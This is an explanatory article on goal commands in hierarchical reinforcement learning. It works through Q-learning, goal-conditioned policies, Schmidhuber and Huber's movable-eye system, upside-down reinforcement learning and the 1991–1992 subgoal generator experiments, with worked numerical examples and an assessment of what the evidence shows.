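# Goal commands in hierarchical reinforcement learning: the early designs and what the options framework took from them

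## Background: learning from reward, goals as inputs and control on two levels

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error on more than one level. A higher controller decides what the system should achieve next, and a lower policy picks the individual actions that get it there. In some of these systems, the higher controller gives the lower policy a command, an extra input that specifies a goal such as a place to reach. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, and Leslie Kaelbling published early designs of this kind between 1990 and 1993. Much of the field now uses the vocabulary of the options framework of 1999, in which an option is a course of action with rules for where it may start and when it ends. The problem of where useful intermediate goals should come from remains unsolved. In their survey of the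 field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear what a good breakdown of a task looks like.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a learner, called the agent, takes actions that can change its world. At each time step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a number r, the reward.

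The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that has the correct Q values for the best policy can account for distant rewards just by taking the action with the highest Q value in its current state.

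Christopher Watkins devised Q-learning in 1989 as a way to find those numbers without first building a map of the world. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action b in the new state, add up to a new estimate. Subtracting the old entry gives the error, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1, though their theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The proof requires that rewards are bounded, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, and that the step sizes shrink, but not too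 fast (for each entry, they must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum).

Learning from reward can take a long time when the path is long. As an example, an agent moves through a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10. It starts each trip at square 0 and can step left or right. Entering square 10 earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and all other steps earn nothing. Every table entry starts at 0, and γ is 0.9. α stays at 0.5 instead of shrinking as the rule requires, which does no harm here because nothing is random. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the agent always goes straight from left to right.

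On the first trip the steps up to square 9 change nothing, since each of them compares zero with zero. Only the last step has an effect: Q(9, right) rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip the step out of square 8 leads to a square that now has some value, so Q(8, right) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The values for "right" go on like this:

| After trip | Square 9 | Square 8 | Square 7 | Square 0 |
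|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 0.766 | 0.0004 |
| Correct value | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.387 |

The reward's effect spreads back one square per trip. The value of square 0 first changes on the tenth trip and reaches half its correct level on the nineteenth. Raising α to 1 makes each value correct the first time it changes, but the value of square 0 still doesn't change until the tenth trip.

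A beginner also would not walk straight, because a table full of zeros gives it no reason to prefer right to left. If it flips a coin at every square, and stays put when it bumps into the wall at square 0, its first trip takes 110 steps on average. In a corridor ten times as long, the average is 10,100 steps, and the trip still changes only one entry in the table. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains that in a "flat" method, one with a single level, the length of the path determines how long learning takes, because information about future reward has to spread backwards along it. The corridor exaggerates the problem somewhat, since practical algorithms typically pass errors back over several steps at once, as Klissarov and colleagues note. That fills in the table faster, but it doesn't help an agent that has not yet reached square 10.

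### A goal as an input

The corridor agent can do exactly one thing. Move the reward to square 4, and the highest entry at square 7 still points right, away from it. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gets around this by making the goal g an input alongside the state. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), and at square 7 it can now go left when g is 4 and right when g is 10. One learner serves many goals. The values take the goal as an input too, and the update keeps its shape:

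Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α [ r_g + γ max_b Q(s′, b, g) − Q(s, a, g) ]

Here r_g is the reward under goal g. In the corridor, it would be 1 when the agent enters square g and 0 otherwise. When the agent reaches g, the term for future reward becomes zero.

Using a goal as an input requires no new theory as long as the goal stays fixed. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) explains that the pair (s, g) can be treated as the state of an ordinary decision problem in which actions change s but never g. The problem becomes harder when a higher-level controller that is still learning changes g during an episode.

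The goal also does not affect how the world responds. A step right from square 3 leads to square 4 whatever the agent was trying to do, so the agent can learn about other goals from a step taken for one. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The walk also shows how to get to the dentist, although nobody had commanded that goal.

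Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a compact description, which the policy receives as input, paired with a function that measures achievement. The description may be a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, so a goal need not be a place. Both parts are necessary, since a description with no measure of achievement would give the agent nothing to learn from. Klissarov and colleagues add a third component, a function that determines how long the goal stays active.

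A policy that takes a goal as input is not yet a hierarchy. In the standard setting, engineers fix the set of goals beforehand, and during training a goal may be picked at random for each trip. In a feudal hierarchy, a design from 1992, managers set tasks for workers. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) counts the lower level of this design as an early goal-conditioned policy, but adds that many goal-conditioned methods involve no hierarchy.

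### Picking a policy or sending a command

A higher controller can direct the level below in two ways. It can choose which of several separate policies to run, such as one that walks to square 5 or one that walks to square 10. Or it can send a goal g to a single policy π(a | s, g).

In theory, a collection of separate policies and a single goal-conditioned policy are nearly interchangeable. Colas and colleagues point out that one can always describe a collection of policies as one big policy whose input is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the member to use. Conversely, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one goal-conditioned policy can stand in for a set of options. Klissarov and colleagues go further and argue that a system is hierarchical because of the algorithm by which it defines and learns behaviour, not because of its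 architecture, so even a single undivided network could qualify.

That seems right as a definition, but the choice between one policy that takes the goal as input and a separate policy for each goal still affects what the system can learn. With tables it makes no difference. The corridor has 11 squares, 2 actions and 11 possible goals, so the agent needs 242 numbers whether they are stored in one table or eleven, and learning the entries for goal 7 doesn't help with goal 8. If a neural network that takes the goal's position as a number replaces the table, an adjustment made for goal 7 also changes the output for goal 8, usually in a helpful direction because the two goals call for nearly the same behaviour. The higher controller can even send a goal that never came up in training, and the network has some chance of responding sensibly. With separate policies, the controller can choose only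 from those that already exist, but training one cannot make another worse, as can happen in a shared network.

### What a second level should improve, and what it can cost

Klissarov and colleagues group the hoped-for benefits under exploration, credit assignment and transfer. The corridor can illustrate all three if we generously assume that the lower policy can already walk to any square it receives as a command.

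Goals can speed up exploration, which means finding the reward for the first time. An untrained higher controller can choose squares at random as goals, and the lower policy will walk to each in turn. The agent then first reaches square 10 after 40 steps on average, compared with 110 for the agent that moves by coin flip. Both agents choose at random, but the one with goals keeps heading for the same square until it arrives, so it travels farther between choices.

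Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a late reward. A subgoal is an intermediate state that the agent aims for only because it helps in reaching the final goal. If the higher controller uses square 5 as a subgoal, the trip consists of two decisions, "go to 5" and "go to 10". With the same γ and α as before, the first trip raises the value of the second decision to 0.328, and the second trip raises the value of the first decision to 0.097. The flat learner needed ten trips to raise the value at square 0 to 0.0004. Some of this saving is lost if the lower policy also has to learn to walk, because reward must then propagate back over the five squares of each half.

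Transfer means reusing a learned skill when the task changes. If the reward moves to square 4, the lower policy still walks to named squares as well as before, and only the higher controller has to relearn.

A second level can also hurt performance. If the subgoal is in a side room two squares off the corridor, every trip takes four more steps and the value of the start falls from 0.387 to 0.254. The lower policy cannot recover the difference through practice as long as the higher controller keeps setting that subgoal. There is always an optimal policy that uses only single actions, so a second level cannot improve on the best possible performance, and restricting the agent to a fixed set of longer behaviours may reduce it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors that fails on a door that sticks. An agent that always finishes one behaviour before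 choosing the next is also slow to react when conditions change.

Discovering a task's structure, including its subgoals, can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly with a flat agent, which Klissarov and colleagues call a common pitfall. An agent that faces many related tasks can spread that effort over all of them, but for a single task the effort may never be recovered. When a hierarchical system beats a flat one using subgoals it was given, the comparison leaves out the effort of finding them.

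### Five questions about any design

Two systems may both "send goals to a lower level" and have little else in common. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. What is the command? In the corridor it is the number of a square. It could equally be a full description of a desired state, a direction of travel or an arbitrary code whose meaning the lower policy has to learn.

2. Who sets it? A person may, or a fixed program, or a higher controller that learns. The last case brings trouble with it. While the lower policy is still improving, the same command leads to different results from one week of training to the next, so the higher controller's experience goes out of date.

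3. How does the lower policy earn its reward? The corridor itself pays nothing at square 5. If the lower policy is to learn to go there, something inside the system has to pay it for arriving, and the designer must decide whether it still gets paid when arriving turns out to be useless for the task as a whole.

4. When does the command end? It may end on arrival, after a fixed number of steps, or as soon as another command looks better. A command that ends only on arrival can trap the agent if the lower policy is unable to get there.

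5. Where do the subgoals come from? This is separate from the question of who sets the command, because a higher controller may learn to choose very well from a list that a person wrote. In the corridor the list was written by hand, and square 5 got onto it because anyone looking at a drawing of the corridor can see that it lies halfway. The agent has no such drawing.

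## A movable eye that is told what to find, 1990–1991

One early system steered an artificial eye and took its goal as an input. Schmidhuber and Huber (1991), in *Learning to generate artificial fovea trajectories for target detection*, trained a neural network to move a small window across a picture until it lay on a target. They called the window a fovea, after the spot on the human retina with the sharpest vision. A person chose the target, and the network had to learn which movements led there.

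*Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes a picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high, with an object that covered only a small part of it, at any position and any angle. A network that took in the whole picture would have needed tens of thousands of inputs. The movable eye used about 40, which gave a sharp view at the centre of the window and a coarse one towards its edge. At each step the network received this view and chose a movement, such as a shift to the left or a rotation, which produced a new view. A search usually took about 30 steps.

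No teacher supplied the correct movements. Schmidhuber and Huber specified only what the eye should see at the end, when it had reached the right part of the object and turned to the right angle. As in the corridor, a bad result doesn't show which of the 30 movements caused it. But the final view gives more information than a reward, which is a single number. The difference between the actual and desired views has a separate value for each of the 40 or so inputs, and each value shows whether that input is too high or too low.

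### Training through a model of the world

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. A training method called backpropagation works backwards from the error in the output to calculate, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This requires a formula for every stage between the weight and the error. The effect of an eye movement on the next view depended on the picture, and the network had no formula for that stage.

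Schmidhuber and Huber filled the gap with a second network. The control network, C, chose the movements. The model network, M, learned to predict the next view from earlier views and movements. M could learn from any movement, helpful or not, because the view that followed always supplied the correct answer. And since M was itself a network, a program could calculate how its prediction would change if the movement changed slightly. In Schmidhuber's phrase, M served to "make the world differentiable". Training C then went as follows:

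1. C moves the eye for a whole search. The views come from the real picture, not from M.
2. The program compares the last view x(T) with the desired view d and adds up the squared differences over all inputs: E = Σ (dᵢ − xᵢ(T))².
3. M provides an estimate of how the last view would have changed if the last movement had been slightly different. This turns the error in the view into an error in the movement.
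4. The program carries that error back through C, to the weights that produced the movement and to the view that C had received. From there it goes through M again to the movement before, and so on back to the start.
5. The program adds up each weight's contributions over all the steps and adjusts C.

M's weights stay fixed throughout. If they could change too, M might come to predict the desired view after every movement, and C would learn nothing about moving the eye.

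As a toy example, suppose the eye moves along a line and its view is a single number x, the distance to the target. C has one weight w and makes the movement a = w·x. A movement of 1 actually shortens the distance by 1, but M has learned this badly and predicts only 0.8. With w = 0.2 and a starting distance of 10, the eye moves by 2 and then by 1.6, ending 6.4 from the target. As w rises, the final distance falls at a true rate of 16. The calculation through M gives 13.1, which is almost a fifth too low but has the right sign. With a step size of 0.001, w rises from 0.2 to about 0.37, and the next search ends 4.0 from the target. If M had learned left and right the wrong way round, the same calculation would have lowered w and made the search worse.

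In a network with many weights, the corresponding condition is that the estimated direction of improvement should tend to lie within 90 degrees of the true one (their inner product should be positive). Schmidhuber argued that this is enough. The eye had to rely on this weaker condition because no model can predict exactly what will come into view next when an object can be anywhere in the picture. He compared this to someone who looks towards a door. They can't foresee exactly what they will see there, but looking puts them in a good position to recognise whoever comes in.

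A long search causes a separate problem, even with a perfect model. The error passes through M and C once for every step, and each pass can shrink or enlarge it. After 30 steps, about a thousandth of the error remains if each pass multiplies it by 0.8, while a factor of 1.2 makes it more than two hundred times larger. In *Deep Learning*, a retrospective on his group's work in those years, Schmidhuber (2019) credits his student Sepp Hochreiter with identifying this problem in a 1991 diploma thesis. The eye evidently learned despite the problem, which gets worse as tasks take more steps.

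### The goal input vector

So far the program uses the desired view only to calculate the error after the search. C receives no information about the target, so it can learn to find only one target, like the corridor agent without a goal input. Suppose that the same opening view requires a movement of 3 to the left to find one detail and 3 to the right to find another. A network that receives only the view must produce the same output in both cases, and the output with the smallest total squared error is no movement.

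The remedy is an extra input, which Schmidhuber's retrospective calls a "goal input vector". According to the retrospective, this row of numbers represented the user's chosen target and stayed constant while the eye moved. In the notation of the previous section, C became a policy π(a | s, g), where s is the current view and g is the goal vector. C could therefore respond to each new view while its task stayed the same. For the next search, the user could supply a different g, and the program would compare the final view with a different d.

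M needs no such input, since a movement has the same effect whatever the goal. As in the corridor, training C for one target can help with others, because centring the window on a detail requires similar movements whichever detail it is.

### What the experiments covered

Schmidhuber reports that the system learned correct sequences of shifts and rotations, although M's predictions were often wrong. It also learned to follow a moving target, as long as the target moved no faster than the eye could.

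In those experiments M learned first and C afterwards. Schmidhuber and Huber also trained the two networks at the same time, which at first did not work well. If C keeps making the same movements, M learns nothing about other movements and so cannot help C find better ones. They therefore made C's movements partly random by replacing each output with a pair of units, one for the average size of the movement and one for how much it should vary. With this change the eye learned suitable paths. M became accurate only in situations that C usually encountered, which saves effort on a fixed task but could be a handicap when a new target leads the eye somewhere else.

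The evidence that the eye learned to find one target is much better than the evidence that a single network learned to find several. The 1990 overview describes a single desired final view. Its account of the eye doesn't mention a goal input vector, although it does describe a goal input for the subgoal generator, a separate system from the same year. Schmidhuber and Huber's summary of their 1991 paper states that the only goal information was the target's shape. Schmidhuber's retrospective mentions the goal input vector, but not how many targets a single network learned to find. Neither the overview nor the retrospective gives success rates, the length of training or the number of units inside the networks. Together, they show that the eye could learn to find a target and that its design allowed for a choice of targets, but not how well one network could switch between targets or whether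 it could find one that was never used in training.

A recent reconstruction in code, cybertronai's *saccadic-target-detection*, does report figures, though for a much easier task. The picture is 16 by 16 pixels, the eye's window is 5 by 5, and both networks have hidden layers of 32 units. The model learned from 30,000 random movements. The trained controller found the target within 20 movements in all 200 test pictures, while random movements found it in 25.5% of them. The model accounted for only about 61% of the variation in what it had to predict, which supports Schmidhuber's claim that an imperfect model will do. But the target is a blur of light that spreads over most of the picture, so the eye can usually find it by moving towards the brighter side. The program also trains the controller one step at a time, which avoids the problem of sending an error back through 30 steps. It uses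 only one kind of target, and the controller has no goal input.

In one failed attempt in the reconstruction, the model learned to predict only whether the eye had found the target, and the controller succeeded in 6 to 12% of searches, which is worse than chance. The eye had found the target in only about 2% of the training examples, so the model learned to predict failure almost always, and its prediction hardly changed with the movement. The calculation therefore could not show how to improve the controller, which is why learning through a model depends on a goal that the eye can approach gradually.

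### One level only

The system with the eye has no higher controller and no subgoals. The user sets the command before the search, and nothing inside the system replaces it or breaks it into parts. If the best way to find the handle of a cup is to find the rim first and follow it round, C receives no command to "find the rim" and has to learn the detour from the error at the end of the search.

A command input alone therefore makes a learner more versatile but does not shorten the task. The eye can look for different things with the same weights, but each search is still a single chain of about 30 movements with one error at the end. In the same overview, Schmidhuber argued that such methods have significant drawbacks when a long time passes between an action and its consequences, and he proposed the subgoal generator as a step towards a solution.

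### Commands that ask for reward

Schmidhuber (2019) returned to the flat design in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, which proposed a learner whose command states how much reward to collect and how much time it has to do so. He presented it as a continuation of the goal inputs of 1990. The name comes from the reversed role of reward. Q-learning predicts future reward and picks the action with the highest prediction, whereas an upside-down learner takes the desired reward as an input and outputs an action.

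Its training resembles imitation of the agent's own past behaviour. The program records the agent's observations, actions and rewards, then picks any two moments in the record and adds up the reward between them. The network learns to produce the action that the agent took at the first moment, given what the agent observed then, the length of the interval and the total reward. The agent's actions over that interval are an example of how to get exactly that much reward in exactly that much time, whatever the agent was trying to do. Giving old experience a new goal is called relabelling. It produces many training examples from a short record, because 1,000 steps contain about half a million pairs of moments.

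An agent in the corridor might step left from square 7 to square 6 and then walk right until it reaches the reward at square 10. Its first visit to square 7 becomes an example in which the action "left" leads to a reward of 1 in five steps, and its second becomes an example in which "right" leads to the same reward in three. Given the command "1 in three steps" at square 7, the network will go straight to the reward, even though the only recorded trip included a detour. The time span also replaces the discount factor γ, which Schmidhuber regarded as a distortion of the real rewards.

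The command can come from a user or from a simple rule. Schmidhuber suggests, for example, asking for twice the highest total reward the agent has ever achieved. No example in the record matches such a command, so the result depends on how well the network generalises. Some commands are impossible to carry out, such as getting from square 7 to square 10 in two steps. The learner can also take other kinds of command, such as "more than this much reward" or, as with the eye, a particular final view.

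According to Schmidhuber, a pilot version outperformed traditional algorithms on certain challenging problems in the first experiments, which a separate paper describes. Results on selected problems show that the method can work, but not that it is better in general.

The basic method has trouble when rewards depend on chance. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1, and a second gives 10 once in a hundred presses and otherwise nothing. Every reward of 10 in the record followed a press of the second button, so the command "get 10" leads the network to press it, even though its average reward is only 0.1. Schmidhuber's remedy is to train on expected rewards. The program averages the rewards that followed the same action in the same situation and uses the average as the command. Presses of the second button then count as examples of how to get 0.1, and a network with the command "get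 1" presses the first. These averages are easy to compute for two buttons, but harder for an agent with a camera, which may never receive exactly the same view twice.

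## Schmidhuber's subgoal generator, 1990–1992

In the last part of his 1990 overview, Schmidhuber argued that existing methods, including the one that trained the movable eye, are a poor way to learn a long task when the learner can already do parts of it. Backpropagation through every step assigns blame to all past moments, while methods such as Q-learning assign it only to the most recent ones. Both tend to blame the wrong moments and keep altering skills that already work. Someone who can walk to the station and ride a train doesn't need to relearn either to reach the next town, and lacks only the idea of heading for the station first.

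Schmidhuber's remedy was a network that outputs subgoals. The 1990 overview describes a version with a single subgoal and mentions successful tests with a simulated robot but gives no figures. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning to Generate Subgoals for Action Sequences*, extended the design to several subgoals and described an experiment in detail. Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler (1992), in *Planning Simple Trajectories Using Neural Subgoal Generators*, then tried the design on harder terrain.

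The 1991 paper separates two problems. The "dividing problem" is to decide what counts as a useful skill, where it can start and when it ends. The "conquering problem" is to choose from the available skills and combine them to reach a goal. The subgoal generator deals only with conquering, and the paper assumes something else has already done the dividing.

### Executer, evaluator and generator

The lower policy is a network called the program executer, C. It receives a changing view of the environment, along with descriptions of the start state s and the goal state g that stay constant during a trip. The goal description serves the same purpose as the eye's goal input vector. Schmidhuber calls the pair (s, g) a "program name" because it selects one of the many behaviours C has learned, all of which are stored in the same weights.

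The evaluator, E, is a second network. It takes a pair (s, g) and outputs a number e(s, g) between 0 and 1, which predicts how close C will get to g if it starts from s. An output of 0 means that C is predicted to reach g, and 1 means that it is predicted to end up far from g. The 1990 version reverses this scale. E can learn to make these predictions by observation, as the program runs C on a wide variety of pairs and records where it ends up.

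E predicts what C can do, so a clear path is not enough for an output of 0. If C has never learned to walk north, e should be close to 1 for a goal directly north, even across open ground. In later vocabulary, E is a goal-conditioned value function, a network or table that estimates how well a given goal can be reached from a given state. A single output covers the whole trip, however many steps C needs.

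The higher controller is the subgoal generator, S. It receives the start and the final goal of a task that C can't manage in one go, and it outputs one or more subgoals. Each subgoal is a state description in the same format as g. C can therefore take it as the goal of one trip and then as the start of the next. For a task with start s₀, subgoals s₁ to sₙ and final goal sₙ₊₁, the ideal is a chain in which E predicts success on every leg:

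e(s₀, s₁) = e(s₁, s₂) = … = e(sₙ, sₙ₊₁) = 0

### How the generator learns without examples

Nobody supplies S with correct subgoals. The program instead calculates how far the current chain is from the ideal:

J = ½ Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ e(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)²

J is half the sum of the squared outputs of E, one for each leg. Since E is a neural network, the program can work out how its output would change if either end of a leg moved slightly. One round of training goes like this:

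1. S outputs the subgoals for a task.
2. The program makes n + 1 identical copies of E and feeds each one the two ends of a leg.
3. The desired output of every copy is 0, so any positive output counts as an error. Backpropagation carries each error through its copy of E to the two ends of the leg.
4. Every subgoal is the end of one leg and the start of the next, so it receives two error signals. The program adds them.
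5. The sum passes back into S and changes S's weights.

The program repeats this until J reaches zero or stops falling. For subgoal sᵢ, the sum in step 4 is

∂J/∂sᵢ = e(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) · ∂e(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)/∂sᵢ + e(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) · ∂e(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)/∂sᵢ

Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler compare the two terms to forces that may pull a shared subgoal in different directions. The search stops when they balance. E's weights stay fixed throughout, like those of the eye's model network M. Otherwise, E could learn to predict success for everything, which would bring J to zero.

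In an invented example, C can only walk in straight lines and has to get from (0, 0) to (2, 0), with a boulder in between. S outputs one subgoal at (1, y), and only y can change. The boulder gets in the way less as the subgoal moves north, and each of the two legs has a cost of max(0, 1 − y). For y < 1, this gives J = ½(1 − y)² + ½(1 − y)² = (1 − y)², with slope −2(1 − y). At y = 0.2 the slope is −1.6, so a step size of 0.25 moves the subgoal 0.4 north.

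| Updates | y | Cost of each leg | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Each update halves the remaining distance to y = 1. C takes no steps during this search, because the program does the whole search by calculation with E. Unlike this example, the real method changes the weights of S rather than y itself, so an update for one task also shifts the subgoals that S outputs for other tasks.

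This improves on the eye's training method, in which the error had to pass back through every movement. Here, an error on a leg passes through only one copy of E to reach the subgoal, however many steps the leg takes. Schmidhuber describes the older method as making the effects of a program differentiable with respect to all its actions, and the new one as making them differentiable with respect to the program's name.

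### An obstacle with two ways round

So far, C could pass the boulder only to the north. If C can also pass it to the south, each leg costs max(0, 1 − |y|), and the direction the subgoal moves depends on where the search begins. From y = 0.2 the subgoal moves north as before, while from y = −0.2 it moves south, to −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9. At y = 0 the cost peaks and the two directions are equally good, so the search has no slope to follow.

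In this case either route works. But suppose there is also a marsh to the south, which keeps the cost of each leg there at 0.3 or more. A search that starts at y = −0.2 moves to −0.6 and then to −0.8, where the cost is 0.3 and a small move in either direction doesn't change it. J remains at 0.09, although a subgoal at y = 1 would bring it to zero. Gradient descent only makes changes that lower J, so it can't move the subgoal across the middle, where J is higher, to reach y = 1.

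Such a dead end is a local minimum. Schmidhuber's 1991 procedure treats a search that ends in one as having found no solution. The program can detect the failure because J is above zero, but it can't determine whether a better route exists. It could start again from other weights or allow another subgoal. Roboticists were struggling with the same problem at the time. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) cites two accounts of it from 1991 and a remedy from 1992 that requires a map of all the free space in advance, which S doesn't have.

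### All subgoals at once or one after another

Schmidhuber designed two versions of the subgoal generator, S. The one-shot version outputs the whole list of subgoals in one pass. For three subgoals on a plane, it has six outputs, two coordinates for each subgoal. A task that needs four subgoals requires another network with eight outputs.

The recurrent generator outputs one subgoal at a time. It first receives the start and the final goal, and outputs s₁. It then receives s₁ in place of the start and outputs s₂, and so on, so one network can produce a list of any length. Training is more complicated because moving s₁ changes both the first two legs and the input from which S computes s₂, so the program has to carry errors back through the successive uses of S. This chain of uses grows with the number of subgoals, which is still far smaller than the number of steps.

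This version's input contains the current position in the chain and the final goal, but not the number of subgoals still to come. With fixed weights, it therefore has to choose the same s₁ for a given start and goal whether the trip has two legs or six, a restriction that the one-shot generator avoids.

Neither version determines how many subgoals a task needs. Schmidhuber's simplest suggestion is to try the task with no subgoals, then one, then two, until an attempt succeeds. He also proposes a fourth network that would learn from these trials to predict the smallest sufficient number.

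The papers hardly discuss when a command ends. C pursues a subgoal until its program ends, and the next program is named as if C had reached that subgoal. If C stops a little short, it starts the next leg from a point that E did not evaluate. J has no term for this, so small misses can add up over a long chain. There is also no rule for dropping a subgoal partway through.

### One obstacle in a square, 1991

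The 1991 experiment took place in a simulated square with sides of length 1 and an obstacle in the middle. Rudolf Huber, the student who had worked on the eye, wrote the program. An artificial animal could move up to 0.05 in each of the four compass directions per time step. A trip ended when the animal hit the obstacle or after about 20 steps, just enough to cross from one side to the other at full speed. All three networks were small, with 20 hidden units each (the units between input and output).

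Schmidhuber trained them one after another:

| Network | What it learned from | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| C | The direction of the straight line to the goal, computed at every step | 100,000 trips |
| E | How far from the goal C came to rest | 1,000,000 examples |
| S | The errors that came back through E | About 10 iterations to find suitable subgoals |

C learned to walk roughly straight from any point to any other, and it walked into the obstacle if that was in the way, so S had to supply subgoals that led around it. S trained on pairs of points for which C had no working program. Within about ten iterations at a learning rate of 1.0, it had found subgoals that led the animal past the obstacle. Schmidhuber reports that with more examples and a smaller learning rate, S soon produced suitable subgoals for "a whole variety of situations", but he gives no success rate and doesn't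 say how many of those situations were new to the network.

The ten iterations took little work only because E had already learned from a million trips by C, one for each training example. That effort is worthwhile if S will have to solve many tasks in the same square, but not for a single task. The paper does not compare this method with a learner that tackles the detour directly.

C also had a teacher, a program that computed the straight line to the goal at every training step and gave C the correct direction to move. This was supervised learning, without rewards. In his retrospective, Schmidhuber describes the design as a reinforcement learning machine whose evaluator learns to predict rewards or costs. The general design allows for reinforcement learning, since C may learn its programs by any method, and for learning at all levels together, but the experiment tested neither. The 1991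 paper leaves the latter to future research. E's predictions go out of date if C improves after E has learned them.

The targets for E are puzzling, because an evaluator that learned them perfectly would give S little guidance. E learned to output 1 whenever C came to rest more than 0.1 from the goal, and smaller values only within that distance. An animal that runs into the obstacle usually stops much farther away than that. Moving its goal slightly leaves it stuck, so the target stays at 1. When the goal has moved far enough for the straight line to clear the corner, the target drops at once to 0 or close to it. A perfect evaluator's output would therefore be flat almost everywhere, with a sudden drop at the edge, and S would have no slope to follow in the flat regions.

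S probably succeeded because E was inexact. A network with 20 hidden units can only approximate a sharp step with a slope, and following that slope would have led S towards open ground. If so, a larger and more exact evaluator might have been less useful to S. The eye's training also depended on a goal that the learner could approach gradually.

Schmidhuber took the experiment as a constructive example showing that subgoal generation, which people thought of as a symbolic process, is compatible with neural networks. The experiment supports this modest conclusion.

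### Swamps, 1992

Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler replaced the solid obstacle with circular swamps, which the simulated animal could cross with a penalty. Each swamp is shaped like a cone pointing downwards, and the penalty for a path is the depth added up along the part inside the swamp. For a swamp with radius 1 and depth 1, a straight path through the centre has a penalty of 1, a straight path that passes half a radius from the centre has a penalty of about 0.54, and a path that stays outside has none. The penalty falls gradually as the path moves towards the edge, which avoids the abrupt change at the edge of a solid obstacle. Path length isn't penalised, so a long detour is as good as a short one, though the paper notes that a penalty for length would be easy to add.

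Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler argue that ordinary reinforcement learning would take "nearly forever" on such terrain if each step is tiny compared with a swamp, and that it would have to start from scratch for every new task. They did not run ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison.

In the experiments, C and E were no longer learners at all. The paper assumes that C can make any straight movement and that E already contains the exact cost of each one, which the program computed from the geometry by formula. Only S had anything to learn, and it had 40 hidden units. The paper reports two searches:

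| Task | Generator | Subgoals | Learning rate | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large swamp | Recurrent | 2 | 0.03 | 20 |
| Many swamps | One-shot | 5 | 0.002 | 22 |

In the examples shown, the method placed five subgoals among many obstacles about as quickly as two around a single obstacle, and both examples ended in what the paper calls a satisfactory solution. Neither the 1991 paper nor the 1992 paper contains an experiment in which both levels learned from reward, since C learned from computed straight lines in 1991 and had nothing to learn in 1992.

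The paper's text describes S as minimising the sum of the costs, but the formula for J adds up their squares. Two legs that cost 2 each give J = 4, while legs that cost 3 and 0 give J = 4.5, so minimising J favours the first path even though its total cost is higher. A subgoal can also lower J without changing the route. If the path runs straight through the centre of the swamp with radius 1, a subgoal at the centre splits the cost of 1 into two halves, and J falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither effect matters when the search finds a path with no cost, because both measures are then zero, but the paper points out that some environments don't allow such a path.

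The more serious weakness is that S generalized poorly. A single task doesn't require S, because two subgoals on a plane are four numbers and five are ten, and a program could adjust those numbers directly by the same gradients. A network with 40 hidden units is useful only if, after training on many tasks, it can immediately output good subgoals for a new pair of start and goal. Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler trained S on randomly chosen pairs and tested it on others. In most nontrivial cases, it "did not generalize very well", and its subgoals for unseen pairs were often far from optimal. This result is less encouraging than the "whole variety of situations" reported the year before, but it is more informative because the terrain was harder.

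The paper doesn't explain the failure, but the boulder example suggests one possible reason. Suppose S has learned to send the animal north of a swamp for one pair of points and south of it for a similar pair. The output of a small network tends to change gradually with its input, so for pairs in between, S may put the subgoal in the swamp. S also receives only the coordinates of the start and the goal, so it can learn where the swamps are only from E during training. If a swamp moves, S must learn again.

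Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler also expected that large applications would need some way of dealing with local minima, which had played no major role in their simple experiments. They noted too that the method requires an evaluator whose output changes smoothly with its input, which may be hard to obtain or unsuitable in some domains.

Researchers at the same university in Munich followed up the idea at least once. Eldracher and Baginski (1993), in *Hierarchical planning using neural subgoal generation*, reported that such a system could produce meaningful subgoals. They wanted to avoid building a complete model of the world, because the effort required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which a robot can move.

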